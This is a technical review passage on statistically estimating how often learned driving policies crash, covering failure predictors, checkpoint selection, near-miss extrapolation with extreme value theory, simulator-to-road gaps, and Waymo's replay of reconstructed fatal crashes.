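The driving experiments used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The policy drove alone, the starting situation was the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counted as a crash. The humanoid experiments, in which a fall counted as a failure, show how the method performs when failures are much rarer, but they are not evidence about driving.

| | Driving | Humanoid control |
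|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five policies. The last two give the number of runs after which 95% of estimates were within a factor of three of the true rate.

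In driving, random testing took 2.7 hours on average to find a crash for the median policy. The predictor took 1.1 minutes, plus about five minutes of training. The saving was larger for finding a crash (about 200-fold) than for estimating the crash rate (14-fold) because a search can concentrate on the worst tracks, while an estimate has to cover every kind of crash.

A factor of three is a lenient standard, since an estimate that missed half of all crashes would still pass. The researchers also tried stricter and looser standards, and the predictor still did clearly better. They had good reference rates, from 5 million naive runs in driving and 20 million in humanoid control. The greater weakness is that the driving task was easy to test. The median policy crashed about once in 1,000 runs, on a track with no other cars, so these results are weak evidence about a policy that crashes once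 in a million runs in city traffic.

The researchers also tried replaying the situations that had caused failures in training. For the median humanoid policy, replay took 10,000 runs to find a fall, and for one of the five policies it found none. In driving, the policies had trained on tracks with sharper bends than the test allowed, so fewer than 20 of the recorded crash tracks were valid in the test, and none of those made the finished policies crash. The predictor still worked, so it must have learned something that generalized beyond the recorded crash tracks.

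### Do finished policies crash where earlier ones did?

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct check. The researchers reran three finished policies in situations logged during the policies' training. One policy drove alone on generated tracks in the DonkeyCar simulator, where leaving the road counted as a failure. Another parked a car among parked vehicles.

The outcome changed on 10.0% of the 5,162 driving tracks, with 227 going from failure to success and 291 from success to failure. These totals imply that the finished policy failed on about 62% of the tracks where an earlier version had failed, but only 6% of the others. In parking, where 2.0% of outcomes changed, the figures were about 40% and 0.5%.

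An early failure is therefore a strong warning sign. But about 44% of the finished driving policy's failures happened on tracks that an earlier version had completed. A tester who only replayed old failures would have missed them. Some of these changes in outcome are probably due to chance, because outcomes vary between runs and the comparison used one run of each.

The pattern can even carry over between different driving programs. In the Waymo study *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) trained a predictor on simulated collisions and near misses by several planning programs under development. They then tested a new imitation policy that had not been used to train the predictor, and it collided more often in the scenes the predictor rated as harder. The researchers didn't try to make the scores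 match real probabilities because collisions were too rare.

### What later work has kept and changed

Later researchers have mostly used training logs to find failures. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, start from situations that caused failures in training and alter them step by step to raise the predicted risk. The policy failed on 42 of 100 DonkeyCar tracks generated this way with their most productive setting. It failed on 5 when they picked the riskiest of many random tracks, as the DeepMind researchers had done, and on 1 when they chose tracks at random.

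The 42 may be higher than the number of new failures found, because a search that starts from old failures can find them again. Xu and colleagues, who count only new failures, found that in one such driving search an average of 33.0 out of 36.8 failures were exact copies of failures in the log.

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, keep Biagiola and Tonella's predictor but also reward variety in the search. Their search found up to 83% more distinct failures in the driving task. Xu and colleagues replace the predictor with a world model, a network that predicts how each run would unfold. Of 50 DonkeyCar tracks it proposed, an average of 12.2 produced new failures, compared with 6.8 for the best competing predictor.

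All three methods drop the training iteration as an input, so an old failure counts as much as a recent one once it is in the training data. Biagiola and Tonella reduce this problem by discarding the earliest part of the log. The three studies support the claim that early failures help locate later ones, but none of them estimates a crash rate, so they don't extend the DeepMind result on measuring how often a driving policy crashes.

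Other researchers use failure predictors to improve training. *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (2023) describes a system that trains a predictor on a driving policy's collisions, then trains the policy more on scenes where it is likely to fail. In the Waymo study, emphasising hard scenes in training cut collisions by about 15% with a tenth of the data.

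### When a new kind of crash appears

The method has trouble when further training gives the finished policy a weakness that its earlier versions didn't have. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested a warehouse robot that, in one of three kinds of test, stopped at gaps too narrow for it. After extra training, two new versions got through more of the passable gaps cleanly but never stopped at the impassable ones.

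In the earlier example with sharp bends, suppose the policy develops a new fault late in training that affects one in 1,000 ordinary tracks and makes it crash on them one time in ten. This doubles the true crash rate, but the predictor still rates those tracks as safe. A guided test of 39,000 runs would include about 19 runs on those tracks and produce two such crashes on average. One test in seven would produce none, and its estimate would be about half the true rate. For the new fault, the guided test is no better than a naive test with half as many runs.

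Uesato and colleagues offer several safeguards:

- A predictor trained on weaker policies usually overestimates risk, which makes it less likely to dismiss a dangerous situation.
- For the humanoid, they used a type of network that predicts a higher risk when a situation is unlike anything in the log.
- The tester can run a naive test of the same size alongside the guided one, and use the naive estimate if it is based on at least several crashes. This at most doubles the cost.

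The first safeguard, overestimating risk, helps only if the predictor exaggerates the risk of apparently safe situations more than that of dangerous ones. As the factorised example shows, overestimating every risk by the same factor doesn't change which situations the test selects. The second safeguard helps with unfamiliar situations, but not with a familiar junction that the policy has recently started to handle badly. The parallel naive test covers both cases, but only for crashes common enough to occur in it.

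To limit the harm from errors in their model of human drivers, Liu and colleagues also mix some normal driving into their sampler.

### The last checkpoint isn't always the safest

A developer who can estimate failure rates quickly can also use the estimates to choose between checkpoints. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid checkpoints, evenly spaced through training after the early period of frequent falls. They ran each one 160,000 times to get reference failure rates, using 231 processor-days in total.

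Some later checkpoints fell more often than earlier ones, and the last was not a safe choice. Two checkpoints never fell, but the ranking of the best checkpoints is uncertain, since even a policy that falls once in 100,000 runs has a 20% chance of completing 160,000 runs without a fall.

Random testing couldn't rank most of the 50 checkpoints, because 36 of them had not fallen once after 500,000 runs, more than the policy's whole training took. The predictor quickly identified the weak ones, and the checkpoint it selected was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

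Progress is probably uneven because such rare failures barely affect the average reward, so training hardly corrects them. Small changes to a network can also greatly alter its behaviour. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) found that the performance of imitation policies could swing widely between neighbouring training steps, while the loss changed smoothly.

Uesato and colleagues didn't repeat the checkpoint comparison for driving, and the driving evidence from other sources is indirect. When Xu and colleagues reran tracks from the training of a DonkeyCar policy, the finished policy failed on 12.8% of them, compared with 11.5% for the earlier versions that had driven them during training. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 200, although a difference in simulator conditions could also explain it. In *DriveMLP* (2026), the training reward kept rising until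 about 80 million steps, but the driving score on validation scenes, which measures more than crashes, levelled off at around 50 million without declining.

Quicker ways of choosing a checkpoint can also mislead. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 checkpoints of a driving policy and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to do worse in closed-loop tests. *Lao Siji* (2026), an adaptation of the openpilot driving software, reports that longer imitation training gave the lowest open-loop error among similar variants but also added the most scenes scored zero for an at-fault failure. The same problem occurs in robot manipulation, where *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) found that validation loss picked out the best of 12 checkpoints only 31% of the time.

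### The checkpoint with no crashes

Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest crashes is sensible, but its test result then makes it look safer than it is. Suppose a developer has 50 checkpoints that each crash once in 2,500 episodes on average, and tests each for 10,000 episodes. Each checkpoint is expected to crash four times and has only a 1.8% chance of not crashing at all, but the chance that at least one of the 50 has no crashes is 60%.

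If the developer picks that checkpoint and applies the rule of three, they will conclude with 95% confidence that its crash rate is below one in 3,333. This is wrong, because the checkpoint is no better than the other 49 and would crash four times on average in another 10,000 episodes.

If the checkpoints really differ, the one with no crashes is probably among the better ones, but its result is still partly luck. Even moderate differences can be hard to confirm. *MOVER* (2026) compares two separately trained driving models, which had 29 and 18 collisions in 15,357 open-loop checks. If the models were equally good and the checks were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 14% of the time. The checks weren't fully independent, so the evidence is even weaker.

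The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of episodes and measure its crash rate on another. Bronstein and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the lowest combined rate of collisions and road departures on validation scenes, then tested it on separate scenes. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise chooses driving checkpoints on a development set and reports results on a sealed test set. In ship navigation, *JaxNaviSim* (2026) found that choosing checkpoints on a separate month of data avoided some checkpoints that had got worse late in training.

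The final measurement needs as many episodes as any other test of a single policy. A failure predictor can reduce that number, provided the developer fixes both the checkpoint and the predictor before the test begins. Testing on new episodes removes the effect of luck in choosing the checkpoint, but not errors shared by the selection and test episodes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) points out that splitting the data doesn't correct a biased model. For example, if a simulator makes other drivers too cooperative, checkpoints that rely on their cooperation will look safer than they are, both during selection and in new episodes from the same simulator.

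## Can near misses stand in for crashes?

Near misses are common enough to show quickly that a policy's driving has changed, but they are unreliable for estimating its crash rate. The estimate is extrapolated from near misses to collisions, and a small change in the fitted curve can change the result by a factor of hundreds. It also leaves out crashes that don't follow the pattern of the near misses.

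### What counts as a near miss

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded by Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. On local roads in California, drivers braked hard about once per 33 miles and crashed about once per 133,000 miles. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, which would require about 3,200 miles of driving for hard braking and 12.7 million for crashes.

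A hard-braking event is any deceleration above a set threshold. It is easy to record because it requires only the car's speed, but a hard stop for a plastic bag counts as much as one for a child. Two other common measures, time to collision and post-encroachment time, take account of both road users. Time to collision is also used to guide some of the simulation methods described earlier. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, such as the 0.8 seconds between a cyclist clearing a spot and a car reaching it.

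Two situations with the same time to collision can differ greatly in danger. A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds, and so does a car 50 metres behind and closing at 25 metres per second. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, the first car can avoid a crash by braking gently, at 1.25 m/s². The second has to brake at 6.25 m/s², which is most of its braking capacity.

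The brake threat number captures this difference by dividing the braking a car needs by the most it can manage. If both cars can brake at up to 8 m/s², they score 0.16 and 0.78. A car that scores above 1 can't avoid the crash by braking alone. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis partly funded by Volvo Cars, Åsljung (2022) found that this measure gave more credible crash estimates than time to collision.

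Even with the brake threat number, the failure count depends on how the number is calculated. In Åsljung's simulations of vehicles cutting in, calculating it afterwards from the vehicles' actual movements gave only a quarter as many failures as predicting each vehicle's movement by assuming constant acceleration.

### Why disengagements are different

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, required companies testing in the state to record disengagements (handovers from the system to a human driver) that happened because the technology failed or because safety required them.

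A near miss has a physical margin that can be measured and extrapolated to zero, the point at which a crash occurs. A disengagement often has no such margin because it is only a decision, sometimes made with no other vehicle nearby. A driver who takes over early can also prevent a near miss from appearing in the data. For supervised cars, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) therefore treats interventions and near misses as evidence about the human and the system together.

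California dropped the disengagement reports in 2026. The *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains that the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had also lobbied against expanding them. The new rules instead require reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

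A regulator would understandably want to count something more frequent than crashes. The rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a passenger car can test without one, and average human drivers would have about 0.2 police-reported crashes over that distance. But the DMV dropped a proposal that companies explain the cause of each braking event, so the counts alone won't distinguish good emergency stops from needless ones.

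### From near misses to a crash rate

A count of near misses doesn't give the chance of a crash, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out. Extreme value theory is the usual way to estimate that chance from near misses. Engineers also use it to decide how high to build a sea wall, because they have records of ordinary storms and need the chance of a flood higher than any on record.

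For driving, the analyst picks a threshold u, such as a post-encroachment time of 1 second, and keeps only the approaches closer than that. The excess s is how far the margin fell below the threshold, so a margin of 0.7 seconds has an excess of 0.3. If the threshold is extreme enough, the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > s) = (1 + ξs/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large ones become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−s/σ). When ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|. A crash is a margin of zero, or s = u, so

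crash rate = near-miss rate × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Take a policy that has one approach closer than 1 second per 1,000 miles, with σ = 0.1 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a crash | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | no crashes ever |
| −0.05 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1.05 billion |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 22 million |
| 0.05 | 1 in 3,300 | 3.3 million |
| 0.10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 million |

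Raising ξ from −0.05 to 0.05 makes crashes about 315 times as frequent, but the near misses look almost the same. The share of near misses with a margin below 0.8 seconds rises only from 12% to 15%.

With n near misses, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n. After 400,000 miles, the policy would have had about 400 near misses. The standard error would then be 0.05, and a 95% interval centred on zero would cover every value of ξ in the table. Errors in σ partly offset errors in ξ, but the crash rate would still be uncertain by a factor of more than 50 in either direction.

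More driving makes the estimate more precise, but if the true ξ is zero, estimating the crash rate to within a factor of two takes about 13,600 near misses, or 13.6 million miles. Reaching the same precision by counting crashes takes about eight crashes, or 176 million miles. Extreme value theory therefore reduces the distance 13-fold in this example, which is useful but far less than the 22,000-fold difference in frequency between near misses and crashes. The estimate also depends on the fitted curve continuing all the way to a crash.

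A looser threshold gives more near misses, but it also includes ordinary driving that may follow a different curve. Analysts usually choose the loosest threshold at which the fitted ξ is stable. Åsljung notes that finding this threshold often relies on experience.

### Comparisons with real crashes

Researchers first tested the idea on human traffic. Older methods estimated crashes by multiplying near misses by a fixed ratio, and *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* criticises them for assuming the same risk at every location. *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, Songchitruksa's dissertation from the same project with Andrew Tarko at Purdue University, instead used extreme value theory to estimate the risk of right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. Its data were eight-hour recordings of post-encroachment times.

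The extrapolation had to go a long way, because a junction with five such collisions a year would average only one every 220 or so eight-hour periods. Measurement was also a problem, since the video-processing software Songchitruksa tried wasn't accurate enough. In the worked example with ξ = 0, overstating every margin by 0.1 seconds would make the estimated crash rate per near miss too low by a factor of 2.7.

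Later studies extended the method to other manoeuvres. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* related post-encroachment times from 4,189 lane changes to lane-change crashes. It compared the threshold method with block maxima, which keeps only the closest approach in each period.

The best-documented test with car sensors is Åsljung's *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, which used 250,000 km of human driving. Åsljung judged the estimated collision frequencies reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. But two defensible ways of fitting the curve gave different answers. The fit that used only the few most extreme events implied that the drivers were significantly safer than average.

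Åsljung attributes this to the drivers being trained test drivers. That may be right, but an estimate that was too low could give the same result. The drivers' own crashes couldn't show which explanation is right, because at the US rate for surface streets, average drivers would have had only about 0.6 police-reported crashes of any kind over that distance. Åsljung's earlier thesis, *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (2017), says the method still had to be validated for automated vehicles.

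Work on automated cars has mostly tested whether near misses predict other near misses, which is easier than predicting crashes. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fitted an extreme value model to Waymo sensor data and checked it against near misses held back from the fit. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. Extrapolating to crashes depends on the severe end, so the error there is a warning sign, even though it was on the cautious side.

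*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes studies from 2025 and 2026 that use automated cars' sensors to estimate the crash risk of roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The studies do not estimate how often the cars' own driving policies crash.

Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, come closer to answering that question. They used the brake threat number and field data from Volvo cars to estimate the average time between failures, with confidence intervals. The intervals cover the uncertainty in fitting the curve, but we would need to compare the estimate with later crashes to show that the curve gives the right crash rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reviews ways of shortening road tests and concludes that none can fully replace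 road testing.

### Does the ratio of near misses to crashes stay the same?

Li and colleagues cite two conditions for using near misses in place of crashes: near misses and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Their results support a correlation, but the ratio of hard-braking events to crashes varies by road type. Their California data had about 4,000 hard-braking events per crash on local roads and about 600 on controlled-access highways. Applying the local ratio to the highways would underestimate the crash rate there by a factor of almost seven.

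The correlation also differed between states. If the paper's logarithms are natural, ten times as much hard braking was associated with a 70% higher crash rate in Virginia but only a 5% higher one in California, after allowing for road type, lanes and ramps. The true associations may be stronger, because the braking data covered only a recent month while the crash data went back ten years. These comparisons are between places, but a ratio that varies between places may well vary between drivers too.

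A learned policy may crash more or less often per near miss than human drivers do. It is never distracted by a phone, so it may pass close to other cars while fully in control and crash less often per near miss. But it may also fail to detect an obstacle at all, and then only luck determines how close it comes to hitting it.

In the earlier example with ξ = 0, ordinary near misses lead to one crash per 22 million miles. Suppose the policy also fails to detect an obstacle once per million miles and hits it one time in ten. That adds one crash per 10 million miles, so the true total is one per 6.9 million. But these failures make up about one in 1,000 near misses, too few to change the fitted curve much, so the estimate could stay near one per 22 million.

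Some dangerous driving may not register as a near miss. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after some of them drove through construction zones, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). A car that drives smoothly into an empty closed lane doesn't have to brake hard or come close to anyone.

Crashes in which another driver hits the policy's car need a separate measure, because the gap to the car ahead is a poor measure of that risk and hard braking can cause such a crash. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's advantage over human drivers was much smaller for these crashes than for running into the car ahead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of California's early test reports in which most crashes involved another vehicle hitting the automated car from behind.

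### Training a policy on the measure

The ratio can also change from one checkpoint to the next, especially if developers train the policy to keep a safe margin. Suppose they penalize the policy in the example whenever its post-encroachment time falls below 1 second, and its ordinary close calls and the crashes they lead to fall by 90%, while it fails to detect obstacles at the same rate as before. Near misses fall by 90%, but crashes fall by only 28%, from one per 6.9 million miles to one per 9.6 million.

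The training still made the car safer, but it would be a mistake to apply the old ratio and report a 90% reduction in crashes. A developer can make this mistake less likely by reserving one measure for testing, although a policy that keeps longer time gaps will probably improve on related measures too.

### Checking near misses against minor crashes

A fleet operator can check the ratio of crashes to near misses against minor crashes, which are frequent enough to count. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo, 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, a fleet would have 96 in 75 million miles. Waymo's fleet now drives that far in about four and a half months. If near misses predicted the right number of minor crashes for each type of crash and for successive software releases, the operator would have good reason to trust them for the next release.

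Early checkpoints crash often in simulation, so a developer can check with relatively little simulated driving whether the number of crashes per near miss stays the same as training continues. If that ratio changes between early checkpoints, assuming a fixed ratio for the finished policy would be hard to justify.

Neither check covers the most serious crashes. A near miss in a car park and one at 65 mph can have the same time to collision, but only the second would be likely to kill someone if it became a crash. Åsljung suggests developing measures that take severity into account. Checking such measures against deaths would again require hundreds of millions of miles.

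### An alarm instead of an estimate

Near misses are more reliable for spotting a change than for estimating a crash rate. If a software update doubled the near misses in the example, the fleet would have about 200 instead of 100 in the first 100,000 miles after the update, far more than chance could explain. By contrast, if Waymo's serious crashes doubled, the change would probably go unnoticed for more than 10 million miles.

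Åsljung designed a fleet monitor on this principle. It repeatedly updates an extreme value estimate and stops the fleet if the predicted crash rate is too high. In simulation, it stopped unsafe software much sooner than a monitor that relied on crashes. A false alarm leads to some lost service and an investigation, so the ratio doesn't need to be exact. But if a software update leaves the car unable to detect a rare obstacle without changing its everyday driving, the monitor may not raise an alarm before the first crash.

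## Does a crash rate measured in simulation hold on the road?

A simulated crash rate holds on the road only if the simulator reproduces whatever makes the policy crash, and more simulated driving can't show whether the simulator does this. Versions of a policy have ranked in the same order in simulation as in road tests, and a few road tests can correct simulated estimates of everyday driving. Both results are hard to extend to crash rates because road tests contain so few crashes.

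### More runs can't correct the simulator

A crash rate estimated in simulation has sampling error, which comes from chance and shrinks as the number of runs grows. It also has simulator error because the simulator differs from the road, and more runs don't reduce it.

Suppose a policy has 1.2 crashes per million miles on the road. The simulator reproduces the situations that cause 0.2 of them but omits the situations that cause the other 1.0, such as smoke or fallen cargo. After 100 million simulated miles, the estimate would be about 0.20 per million, with a 95% margin of error of 0.09. After 10 billion miles, the margin would shrink to 0.009, but the estimate would still be 1.0 too low. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting would reach the same estimate with fewer simulated miles, but they would not correct this error.

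This simulator can't show that a policy crashes less than once per million miles, even if the policy never crashes in it. The tester could add an allowance for crashes in situations the simulator omits, but would have to measure it on the road. By the rule of three, showing that these situations cause less than one crash per million miles takes 3 million road miles without such a crash. Showing that they cause less than 0.11 per million, the human rate of crashes with a serious injury or death, takes 27 million. A road test of the whole policy could show that its total crash rate is below 0.11 per million in no more miles, provided it had no crashes.

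*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a car passes a simulated test but would fail on the road, from false alarms, which are simulated failures that wouldn't happen on the road. The paper reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulated and real tests. Only 61 used measures from more than one of four areas: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study can therefore show that simulated camera images look real without showing that the car crashes equally often in simulation and on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* finds no rigorous way to convert a simulator's fidelity into a difference in risk.

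### Brakes, sensors and rare situations

Some simulators get basic physics wrong. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes one in which a car could stop from 10 metres per second in less than 3.5 metres, which requires a deceleration of more than 14 m/s². A real car braking hard at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 metres, so it would hit a pedestrian standing 5 metres ahead, while the simulated car would stop in time.

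Small differences in how a car responds to its controls also matter. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* trained policies in one simulator and tested them in CARLA, where cars respond differently. The policies made no meaningful progress there until training randomly varied each car's steering and acceleration response by up to 10%.

Errors in sensing can unexpectedly lower the collision rate. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), one policy trained with exact information about its surroundings had a collision rate of 85–95%. Another version of the training switched to degraded information partway through, and the collision rate fell to 31–48%. That policy became much more cautious and covered much less distance, so its crash rate per mile may have improved less, or not at all.

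A crash rate estimated in simulation can also be wrong because rare situations are more or less frequent on the road than assumed. In the earlier example, a child runs out in one trip in 1,000. If the true figure is one in 300, the crash rate from this danger is 3.3 times the estimate, even if the simulator reproduces every such event perfectly.

Simulators built from recordings also restrict where the car can go. NVIDIA's open-source simulator AlpaSim reconstructs recorded scenes so that it can render them from new positions. According to *Argus* (2026), the images are faithful only near the recorded path, so a run counts as a failure if the car strays more than 4 metres to either side. A wide detour around an obstacle would count as a failure even if it were safe.

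### Other drivers

Most crashes involve another road user, so the behavior of simulated traffic strongly affects the measured crash rate. In AlpaSim, other road users replay their recorded movements and may drive into the policy's car if it isn't where the recorded car was. Traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) reacts, but it stays in its lane and is easy to predict. When copies of the policy drive the other cars, they react just as the policy has learned to predict.

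The policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* relied too heavily on such cooperation. The researchers trained two networks on the map of Tartu for 8 to 10 days each. They then set up 63 scenes in which two copies of one policy approached a junction or roundabout and would collide if neither changed speed. The copies never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, even though the side road had a yield line. Hiding that line changed who yielded in only one scene.

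The copies had evidently developed their own way of deciding who goes first. Human drivers on the main road would expect priority, so the policy might pull out in front of them. This risk can't appear in a test that uses only copies of the policy. Gigaflow's figure of 17.5 years between incidents also comes from a test among copies, although its training included a wide range of driving styles.

Of the two Tartu networks, the one that was better at completing routes scored 17 to 29 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks, while Gigaflow scored 92 to 99. Collisions explain little of this gap. The network hit or was hit by 15 vehicles and one pedestrian in total, which is broadly similar to Gigaflow's total. Red-light violations were a bigger problem, and most of them came from a mismatch between simulators. CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but hasn't fully entered the junction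 when the light turns red, while the training simulator did not. In about 16% of the violations the researchers watched, the policy exploited a loophole by driving around the end of the stop line through the oncoming lane.

In Waymax, with IDM traffic, the two networks collided in 2.2% and 4.3% of episodes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. The researchers examined 56 failures, including departures from the road. In 11%, the policy's car moved into another car's lane and that car hit it. In 14%, another vehicle braked and the policy's car ran into it. Another 20% were false alarms, in which a vehicle appeared directly in front of or inside the policy's car.

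*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested the same planners against eight kinds of traffic. The self-play policy almost never caused a collision in self-play traffic. Against IDM traffic, its at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high and didn't fall steadily over 100 billion training steps. A developer who measured progress only in self-play would therefore have thought the policy was nearly perfect.

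The choice of simulated traffic can change which of two planners scores higher. The table gives average scores out of 100 on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes. A planner scores zero on a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, its score depends on comfort and lane-keeping.

| Other traffic | Rule-based planner | Self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy with a simple reward | 67.1 | 64.6 |
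| IDM | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| Model trained on human driving | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| Replayed recordings | 56.9 | 53.4 |
| Aggressive self-play drivers | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| Cautious self-play drivers | 47.7 | 52.3 |

The rule-based planner scores better in the first four rows and the self-play policy in the last two. The scores measure more than crashes, but a crash rate would depend on the traffic in the same way.

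Unrealistic traffic can also make good driving look bad. *nuPlan-R* (2025) scored recorded human driving at 75.9 out of 100 among IDM cars and 94.3 among cars controlled by a model trained on human driving. A learned planner scored 83.2 and 88.5 in the same two tests, so it outscored the human drivers only among the IDM cars. The recorded drivers were also at a disadvantage because a recording can't adapt when the simulated traffic does something new.

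Traffic models trained on human driving are probably the best option, but *Beyond Simulation* (2025) found that a model with a high realism score may still be a poor environment for training a policy. Behaviour just before a crash is especially hard to model. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, simulated drivers made an emergency response in 22% of crashes, compared with 32% of real crashes. Without real crashes to guide the simulation, the share was 12%. If simulated drivers brake or swerve too rarely, some near misses become crashes and some minor crashes become severe.

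A tester can run the same policy against several traffic models and report how much the crash rate varies. If it varies tenfold, at least some of the estimates must be far from the truth. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since all the models may leave out the same behaviour.

### Correcting simulations with road tests

Testing the same situations on the road and in simulation measures the simulator's error directly. Let F be the road result, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, and G the simulated result for the same situation. With n such pairs and k extra simulations, the control-variate estimate is

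estimate = average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + β × average of G over the k extra simulations

The two terms containing β cancel on average, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly wrong. The simulator only helps to remove some of the chance variation between road tests. If simulation is so cheap that the second average is practically exact, the variance is 1/n times

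Var(F) − 2β × Cov(F, G) + β² × Var(G)

This is smallest when β = Cov(F, G)/Var(G), which leaves

Var(F) × (1 − c²)

where c is the correlation between road and simulated results. With a correlation of 0.5, the tester still needs 75% as many road tests for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.9, 19% are enough.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on a driving policy, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, with 138 paired tests at intersections and 781 extra simulations. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the method cut the variance of the estimated average by 82.9%. Road tests alone would have needed 807 samples to match it. The correlation between road and simulated results was 0.995, so unlimited simulation could have cut the variance by 99%. The actual reduction was smaller because an average from a limited number of simulations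 has its own error. With n paired tests, k extra simulations and a correlation of c, the method multiplies the variance by 1 − c² × k/(k + n).

Such a high correlation is plausible when the simulator rebuilds the same scene for the same policy, since the scene largely determines the distances. The correlation was much lower for a four-legged robot's speed error, at 0.07, and the variance fell by only 0.3%. Luo and colleagues also used open-loop simulations, which take less computation, to predict closed-loop ones. The correlation for a time to collision below one second was 0.43, which allows the variance to be reduced by at most 18% without further modelling.

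Crash rates are even harder to estimate. Let F be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If none of the 138 road tests ends in a crash, every F is zero and so is the measured covariance. The best β then appears to be zero, so the simulations have no effect on the estimate, which is a crash rate of zero with no apparent error. Setting β to 1 by hand doesn't help if the paired simulations have no crashes either, because the estimate is then the uncorrected simulated crash rate.

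Even with a good simulator, estimating the road crash rate requires data from real crashes. Suppose the road and simulated crash rates are equal, and 80% of the situations that end in a crash on the road also do so in simulation. For rare crashes, the correlation between road and simulated outcomes is about 0.8, so using the simulation to adjust the road estimate cuts its variance to 36% of the original. Estimating the crash rate to within 20% would then take about 35 road crashes instead of 96. At the human rate of fatal crashes, that is 1.9 billion miles instead of 5.3 billion.

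Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may not capture rare, safety-critical failures. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines real robot trials with simulations using a closely related method, prediction-powered inference. This method also estimates the simulator's error from paired trials, so it may also miss failures that don't occur in the real trials.

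### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Another approach starts from real crashes. In Waymo's study, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) identified all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing that Waymo would use the results.

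The researchers left out crashes with missing records, roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and vehicles unlike Waymo's own, such as motorcycles. In the remaining 72 crashes, they replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations. They timed the Waymo car's approach so that it would collide if neither vehicle reacted. The other driver took no evasive action, which made the test harder than many real encounters.

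| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In the four that became less severe, another driver turned left across its path, and the software reduced the impact speed by 19 to 66%. The software avoided 32 crashes as the responding driver, 20 of them without hard braking or swerving.

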